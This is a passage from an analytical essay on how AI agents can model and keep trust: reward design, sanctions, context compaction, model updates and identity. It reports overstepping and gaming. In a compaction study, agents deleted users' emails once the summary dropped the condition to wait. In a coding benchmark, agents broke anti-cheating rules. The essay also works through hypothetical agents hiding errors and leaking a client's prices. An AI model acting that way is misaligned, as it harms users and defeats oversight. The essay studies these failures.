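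Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must be like for a Markov reward to express them. They started from preferences over whole histories, including uncertain ones, and identified five conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, it prefers the first to the third.
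- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two it prefers.
- Continuity: if one prospect is best, another worst and a third in between, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the third.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event at the start of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them but can't reverse it.

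The first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. The reward for each event is then the change it makes to the value of the history so far. A Markov reward also requires the fifth condition, which ordinary commitments violate. Suppose A prefers that K translate the lease rather than leave it undone. If both histories instead begin with A releasing K from the commitment, the preference reverses, and A prefers that K not spend its time on the lease.

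Adding the commitment's status to the state solves this, because the reward for translating a lease can then depend on whether K owes the translation. This gives designers another reason to store a relational state. A sufficient state for a reward-maximising agent has to keep whatever the reward depends on, as well as whatever helps the agent predict its partner.

The state should still be short. Twenty events with two possible outcomes each can produce more than a million histories, and an agent can't learn a separate reward for each. This is one reason Abel and colleagues focused on Markov rewards. A ledger of open commitments avoids most of the problem if the order and details of other events don't matter.

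A longer memory can't help with preferences that break the other conditions. Suppose K has to earn as much as possible while leaking A's prices in no more than 5% of contracts on average. A safe method earns $50 and never leaks. A risky one earns $100 but leaks 10% of the time, so K must prefer the safe method. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that K has to use the safe method, and otherwise it can choose. If it would choose the risky method, it earns $75 on average with a 5% chance of a leak, which the rule allows. If it would choose the safe one, it earns only $50, so K now prefers the risky method. This reversal breaks independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind can also break continuity. No single reward can reproduce such preferences, even if it depends on the entire history.

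Using several rewards gives the designer more freedom. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies (policies that never choose at random), some set of Markov rewards can pick out that set. For the delivery schedule, one reward could add a point when K shows it to the first supplier and subtract one when K shows it to the second, while another did the opposite. K would treat the suppliers equally if neither total fell below zero. Bowling and colleagues point out that this freedom requires breaking at least one of the conditions.

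The 5% rule may not be a good model of trust. It would let K flip a coin and use a method that risks a leak if the coin comes up heads, and A would be unlikely to accept the coin flip as an excuse. A rule that K must never send A's prices to anyone is closer to what A wants. That rule removes one of K's possible actions, so K can maximise an ordinary reward over the rest.

### Control, fines and goodwill

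Some of the evidence against treating trust as something to maximise concerns how people respond to being controlled. Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism*, used a trust game in which the investor also stated how much money they wanted back. In one version, the investor could threaten to fine a trustee who returned less. The fine changed what trustees returned, on average, from the tripled investment:

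| Could the investor threaten a fine? | Share returned | Return on a $10 investment |
|---|---|---|
| No | 41% | $12.30 |
| Yes, and did | 30% | $9.00 |
| Yes, but chose not to | 48% | $14.40 |

At these rates, an investor who threatened a fine would have lost money, and one who chose not to would have earned more than if fines had been impossible. Investors decided for themselves whether to threaten, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Fehr and Rockenbach also found that fines did most harm when investors used them to back greedy demands, and that fines that seemed fair did not reduce trustees' goodwill.

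Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, let one player require a minimum performance from another. Most of those under control did less as a result, and most who reacted badly said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust. But control didn't always affect the controlling player's earnings in the same direction. Suppose four checkers would each process 30 invoices and a fifth none, an average of 24. A minimum of five might raise the fifth checker to five but cause the others to drop to 10, giving an average of nine. A minimum of 25 would guarantee at least 25 from everyone, even if it destroyed all goodwill. Kessler and Leider, in *Finding the Hidden Cost of Control*, describe a wider literature in which fines and monitoring can destroy people's own motivation to behave well.

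An agent that maximises money can take all this into account. If A expects fines to reduce returns, it shouldn't threaten them. The experiments are therefore a problem for agents with a poor model of people, not for maximisers in general. They also don't show that an artificial trustee would react the same way, since it may have no goodwill to lose.

A may need a richer state when its partners are people. Trustees returned 41% when the player in A's role could not threaten a fine, and 48% when that player could have threatened one but didn't. No fine was in force in either case, so to predict the difference, A has to remember what it could have done as well as what it did.

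### Trade-offs that people refuse

The anthropologist Alan Fiske offers a more general reason why trust may resist maximisation. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality* (1992), he argued that people organise their relationships in four basic ways, each of which allows different comparisons:

| Kind of relationship | Example | What people compare |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | A family eats from the same pot | Only who belongs and who doesn't |
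| Authority ranking | A junior officer obeys a senior one | Who ranks above whom |
| Equality matching | Neighbours take turns driving their children to school | How far they are from being even |
| Market pricing | A pays K $200 to translate a lease | Prices, rates and other ratios |

Coleman's rule belongs to market pricing, while tit-for-tat is closer to equality matching. A single reward function puts all four kinds of relationship on one scale, which is fairly natural for A's dealings with K but less natural for relationships within a family.

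In *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that people usually accept trade-offs within one kind of relationship but often find trade-offs between different kinds confusing or offensive. Someone who helps a friend move house may be glad to get similar help later but insulted by an offer of $40. Asking them how much money they would take to betray the friend is worse, and naming a figure could damage the friendship even if nobody paid it.

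If people refused such trade-offs absolutely, they would break the continuity condition, because no amount of money could justify even the smallest chance of a betrayal. But hardly anyone can live that way. For example, A might email someone about the private affairs of a friend, K, with a one-in-a-million chance of the message reaching the wrong person. If A sends the email to save $1 worth of effort, A acts as if K's privacy were worth at most $1 million. An observer could calculate such a price from A's choices even if A had never thought of one.

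Fiske and Tetlock's argument is more convincing as a claim about how people want others to make decisions. A friend may object to A's calculating a price even if A then decides to be loyal. A designer could penalise A for calculating in certain relationships, but only if the designer could tell when A had done so. An observer who saw only A's outward actions could not distinguish a loyal agent from one that had calculated that loyalty was worth more this time.

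### Trust as a constraint or a by-product

An agent can also maximise ordinary value and get trust as a by-product. A can try to make money for the firm and use its estimate of K only to choose which contracts to give K. K's reward can depend on how well A's contracts turn out. Neither then gains directly from a higher trust score. Many of the agents trained by Foerster, Meulemans and their colleagues learned to cooperate from ordinary game payoffs, with no reward for trusting or being trusted.

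In the hidden-errors example, this would reverse K's incentives. If K had to bear the costs in the table instead of being rewarded for A's score, K would do best by working carefully and reporting errors, at a cost of $5, as long as the extra care cost K less than the $5 it saved. Someone would have to find some of the hidden errors, but not all. An auditor could check one contract in 20 at random and charge K 20 times the loss from each one, so that on average K paid the full amount. This works only if K can't tell which contracts the auditor will check and the auditor finds the errors that A misses.

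The other option is to make trustworthiness a constraint. For example, A's agreement with K could require K to report every error it knows about, even if this lowers its score. This would stop K from hiding errors. But if K still earned its reward from A's score, it would do better not to look for its own mistakes, since it can't report what it hasn't noticed. The constraint therefore works best with a reward for good results. K also has to know which commitments are open and who can release it from them, so the constraint depends on a relational state even though trust isn't part of the reward.

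This is a good answer to the claim that an agent needs trust as a goal, but it doesn't resolve what to do when constraints conflict. If K promises one client to keep its prices secret and another to disclose anything that affects a purchase, K may be unable to keep both promises. Someone has to decide which promise takes priority, and the clients' trust scores don't determine which.

It is also hard to know whether an agent will obey the constraint when nobody can check. Years of honesty don't prove that it will, just as B's steady cooperation didn't show whether B was merely deterred.

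Finally, an agent that values a relationship only for what it produces has no reason to stay once it finds something slightly better. Suppose another translator, L, is worth $1 more per contract than K after switching costs. By that standard, A should replace K, even after years of good work. K might accept this as normal business, but a friend or long-standing colleague probably would not. A designer could give A a bonus for keeping its existing partners, but would have to decide how large to make the bonus and what a partner would have to do before it no longer applied.

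## Keeping trust through memory loss and model updates

Suppose A decides to stay with K despite the leak. The relationship can still end by accident, because both agents run on language models that lose their working memory during long jobs and that their operators replace from time to time. For the relationship to continue, four things have to persist:

- K's identity: A has to know that the agent it is dealing with today is the one that leaked the prices and owes it a lease.
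- The record: A needs the history and the explanations that came with it, such as K's claim to have secured its mailbox.
- The open commitments: K still owes the lease and the names of everyone who saw the prices.
- A policy that honours them: K could have a complete ledger and, after retraining, no longer act on it.

### When the context runs out

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. When a long job nears the limit, most agents use context compaction, in which a model summarises the job so far and continues from the summary. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever the summary leaves out can't reach the model later in the session. *RECAP* (2026) prompts the model to write "a handoff summary for another agent". That description is fair, because after compaction A is like a new employee reading a predecessor's notes on K.

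Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed how compaction can break an agreement. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when it received a message to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary kept the user's condition in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the condition was lost (37%).

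Repeating the condition after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some of the remaining deletions may have happened because a summary could also change the task. In one session, it described the job as deleting emails rather than suggesting deletions.

Wang and colleagues then added similar conditions to the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Summaries kept 17% of these conditions on average, and cutting the history to its five latest turns kept almost none. With histories of 10,000 tokens, summaries kept about 90% in one of the three settings. The summaries were hardly longer for longer histories, and *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports the same for four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, so the longer A has worked with K, the less space a summary has for each event.

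Those tests mostly used small or open models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 requirements. The summaries dropped only 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its own code to see what it was building, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, K's half-finished translation is on disk, but K's promise to name everyone who saw the prices may not be.

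Repeated summaries lose more instructions. If each summary independently lost 36% of the instructions about how to work, about 11% would remain after five summaries. In a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so part of the increase may have occurred because models that omitted more rules also summarized more often. Agents had begun breaking the rules before the first summary, so forgetting can't explain why they started.

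To fix this, Wang and colleagues extracted users' conditions and stored them separately from the summary. This kept over 90% of the conditions, and models then followed them at least 93% of the time in multiple-choice tests. A ledger of commitments works on the same principle, but it has to stay current, or it will still list promises the creditor has cancelled.

Long-term memory systems, which store notes outside the context window, also have trouble with outdated entries. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tested 14 language models and memory agents, penalising them for using invalidated memories. Eleven scored lower as the benchmark made greater demands on memory, and MemoBase fell from 68.9 to 45.6. Another benchmark, LongMemEval, has 500 questions about past conversations. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) says the questions cover facts, preferences and information spread over several sessions.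 A high score on such questions doesn't show that an agent would keep a promise it remembered.

Keeping the whole history in context doesn't solve the problem either. *Slipstream* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as the context grew, even though all the relevant information was still there.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise to do things their deployment doesn't allow. If K says it will send the names on Monday but can act only when somebody messages it, better memory won't enable it to keep that promise.

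### A verdict without its grounds

A summary may preserve a conclusion and lose the reasons for it. Suppose A's notes on K are summarized as "discretion 0.67, avoid for confidential work", and A then learns that the supplier got the prices from A's own office. With the full record, A could reclassify the leak as a fourth secret kept and raise the score to (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.83. With only the summary, A doesn't know that the score was low because of the leak, so it can't tell that the news is relevant to the score.

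A favourable verdict causes the same problem. If A's notes record only that B is reliable, A can't later exclude the months when B knew A was checking its work. An old verdict repeated in a summary of a summary may also look like new evidence. A short entry listing the main events, their dates and where A learned of them would prevent most of these errors and take up little more space than the verdict.

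### When the model changes

Further training can change how a model behaves without altering its files. Piche and colleagues' language models, for example, became greedy after ordinary reinforcement learning. If the same happened to K, its ledger would still contain the lease, but K might no longer deliver it.

Average accuracy can hide such changes. If B's accuracy on 100 invoices rises from 90 to 95, the new model may have corrected five errors, or corrected ten and made five new ones. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *FlipGuard* (2024) traces the term to image classification and studies negative flips in language models after training on people's preferences. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some updates, with high rates in summarising tasks, where even a small drop in quality could count as a flip. *No Universal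 Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to predict which answers will flip.

These flips matter to a partner that has learned when to rely on the old model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with systems much simpler than today's language models. Players judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer without Marvin. Always accepting the advice therefore earned nothing on average, and players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

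Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new errors, teams scored lower than those that kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because players had to relearn when to trust it.

Suppose a player has learned exactly which 80% of objects Marvin gets right. The player accepts advice only on those and earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. The new Marvin is wrong on 15% of objects, and two-thirds of those errors are on objects where the player trusts it. If the player doesn't adjust, they now accept right answers on 70% of objects and wrong ones on 10%, and earn 0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 1.2 cents per object.

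Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, here 70/80, or 0.875. To raise it, they add a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

L_c = L + λ_c × D, where D = 1(h₁(x) = y) × L(x, y, h₂)

L is the ordinary loss, h₁ and h₂ are the old and new models, and y is the correct answer for case x. The term 1(h₁(x) = y) equals 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Errors on cases that the old model got right therefore count 1 + λ_c times as much as other errors, or three times as much when λ_c is 2.

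When the researchers retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on more data without the penalty, its predictions improved overall, but it kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. A moderate penalty preserved more of those answers with little loss in performance, while a large one made the new model noticeably worse.

The penalty protects everything the old model got right, whether or not anyone relied on it. Bansal and colleagues also define a narrower kind of compatibility that covers only the cases where a particular user trusts the system. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adjusted the training loss to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. These gains are evidence for storing who relies on whom for what, since the important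 cases differ between users.

People may not notice when they should trust a system less. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept their trust after an update made the system worse, and another in which telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures. Even users who notice may not act on it, since according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people's stated beliefs about an AI can change while their reliance on it stays the same.

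An artificial trustor could handle an announced update more systematically. Suppose B has checked 200 invoices without an error, for a beta score of 201/202, or 0.995, and then gets a new model. If A thinks the old results are a tenth as informative about the new model as about the old one, it can count them as 20 successes. The score falls to 21/22, or 0.955, and A rechecks B's $100 invoices until the score is above 0.98 again, which takes 29 more correct checks by B.

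An update gives A a reason to doubt old evidence about B's ability, but A shouldn't discount B's commitments. If B promised to recheck the foreign-currency bills before the operator chose a new model, B still owes the full recheck.

### Replika users after an update

People can also react to an update as if they had lost someone. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, an AI companion app, over reports that minors could get sexual content from it. Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay for everyone, and companions that had taken part in it began replying "let's change the subject".

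De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers read 100 posts that a program had classified as sad, and 40 linked the sadness to the loss of the writer's Replika. A comparison with the year before makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. However, people who post about Replika on Reddit aren't typical users, and some were presumably angry about losing a feature they had paid for.

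The researchers then asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a 100-point scale:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the original |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| The companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

In the cold companion scenario, the companion thought and acted as before except in how it treated the user. That change was enough to make people feel they had lost it, so keeping the name and memories may not preserve a relationship. The option to restore the original reduced mourning, but slightly increased it when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. But these were reactions to a story, and the study measured mourning rather than trust.

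### Why identity must be costly to shed

A can hold K accountable for its record only if K can't easily return under another name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much a community loses when names are free. In their model, randomly paired players play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, and mutual defection earns 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Newcomers replace the players who leave after each round.

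In this game, everyone can cooperate if names are permanent and players defect against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, one can defect, take a new name and pass for a newcomer. Veterans can deter this by sometimes defecting against newcomers while the newcomers cooperate.

Suppose 10% of players leave after each round and veterans exploit newcomers with probability q. A player who changes names has a 90% chance of meeting a veteran in the next round and losing an average of 2q points. It also gives up a veteran's 10% chance of meeting a newcomer and gaining an average of q points. Its expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 2q + 0.1 × q = 1.9q. A defector gains 1 point now and has a 90% chance of staying in the game long enough to take that loss, so defecting and changing names brings no net gain if 0.9 × 1.9q is at least 1. This requires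 q to be at least about 0.58, and exploiting newcomers at that rate lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. A's suspicion of honest newcomers such as F therefore results partly from how easily names can be replaced. Entry fees could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players from changing names would keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick instead propose a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary certifies that a person has only one name in a given community, and encryption prevents even the intermediary from knowing which name it is.

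Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that wanting esteem still gives people who use pseudonyms a reason to behave well. That may be true of people, but an artificial agent may value a good reputation only for the work it brings. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent of this kind. As its reputation brings it more business, it has more to lose by cheating, but it can also steal more.

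Suppose K expects to earn $1,000 from future work for A and could sell the next set of prices for $400. If K would earn nothing more from A after a leak, it would lose money by selling. If K could return under a new name and expect to earn $700, it would lose only $300 in future earnings, so selling would leave it $100 better off. A deposit of more than $100 that K forfeits after a leak would make selling unprofitable again. Gatta and colleagues note that such deposits also make honest work more expensive.

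Easily created identities are already a practical problem. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents, and its contracts have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders and that fake identities were widely used to manipulate reputations. According to *AgentValve* (2026), submitting a feedback record on Ethereum typically costs about 5.5 cents. Removing suspect reviewers left between 16% and 87% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain.

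### Copies that share a past

A permanent name doesn't solve the problem of copying. Suppose K's operator makes five copies of K, each with its memory and good record. If one copy sells A's prices for $400 and A blocks only that copy, the other four can take over its work, and the operator loses almost nothing. Once-in-a-lifetime identifiers work for people because a person can't be copied. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to agents, because anyone can duplicate an agent's abilities at almost no cost.

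The usual answer is to tie each agent to the person or firm responsible for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting other agents see when several agents belong to the same party. A could then count one copy's leak against all five and ignore their praise for one another. Tying agents to a party reduces privacy, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that it may not suit every use. It also doesn't reveal whether the operator has changed the model behind a name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore proposes also identifying agents by fingerprints of their algorithms and behaviour.

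Copying K makes its record harder to interpret, even if every copy is honest. K's history from before the split is evidence about every copy. After the split, an error by one copy is strong evidence about the others if the shared model caused it, but weak evidence if the cause was, say, that copy's unprotected mailbox. Each copy also remembers promising A a lease, but A is owed only one, so somebody has to decide which copy will deliver it. If A tells the first copy that it no longer needs the lease, the second won't know unless the copies share a ledger.

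Users may object to copies for a different reason. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned another 302 users to three groups. One group imagined that their companion could now talk to over 8,000 other people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. On average, this group agreed that the update was a technical improvement, but its mourning score was 40. The score was 21 in the group that imagined better language skills and 14 in the group that imagined no change.

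### A correction as a sign of what matters

Under proposals for "relational alignment", an assistant needs more than accurate memory. In one example, an assistant summarises a user's CV and gets her experience wrong. She tells it that the summary must reflect her ten-plus years in product leadership, and that this is important to her. A week later it makes nearly the same mistake. On this view, the assistant should have stored both the corrected fact and the sign that this part of her career matters to her.

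The second entry can change what the assistant does, so it is worth storing under the sufficiency test. If she later asks the assistant to cut the CV to half a page, an assistant that knows only the fact might remove the leadership roles, but one that also knows they are important would cut something else or ask first. The compaction experiments also give the proposal some support, because summaries were especially likely to lose instructions about how users wanted the work done.

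But one correction is weak evidence of what someone values. She may have wanted only an accurate CV for one application, and an assistant that mentioned product leadership in every later document would be tiresome. The assistant could store its interpretation as a guess, together with her words, and drop the guess if she ignored or contradicted it. I know of no direct test of the proposal's claim that forgetfulness erodes trust faster than malice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, students' ratings fell further after an accusation of deliberate fraud than after one of ignorance, but it didn't test forgetfulness.

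### The case for forgetting

A detailed record of a relationship also contains private information. The user may not want her assistant to remember everything she said about a former employer, and K may want A to delete the details of the leak once they have settled it. Researchers have begun to test whether agents can do this, for example with the benchmark in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026). Deleting the original entry isn't enough if a warning against K remains in a summary. A would then keep its negative judgment of K without the reasons for it, and K couldn't contest it.

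Continuity can also preserve an attachment that isn't good for the user. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users from online fan communities and found that, on average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend. Better memory would probably strengthen such bonds and make the next update more painful. A company also shouldn't always preserve how a companion behaves. If a companion has been sending sexual messages to minors, its maker has to stop that, even if some users feel they have lost a partner.

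Forgetting can also remove outdated distrust. A's low score for F came from one late batch, and it stayed low because A never tried F again. If F has since changed its model, that batch is weak evidence of F's present reliability. But an agent that erases a betrayal can't recognise a second one as part of a pattern.

In Friedman and Resnick's model with permanent names, players can deter defection by remembering only whether a partner broke the rules in the previous round. Even if players make mistakes in up to 10% of their moves, nobody gains by defecting deliberately, as long as fewer than 30% of players leave after each round. A community with permanent names can therefore delete most of its members' histories and still deter defection. A needs a longer record to judge how well K translates, but it could delete the details of a job once they no longer affect that judgement. But the lease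 that K still owes should stay in A's ledger until K delivers it or A releases K from it.
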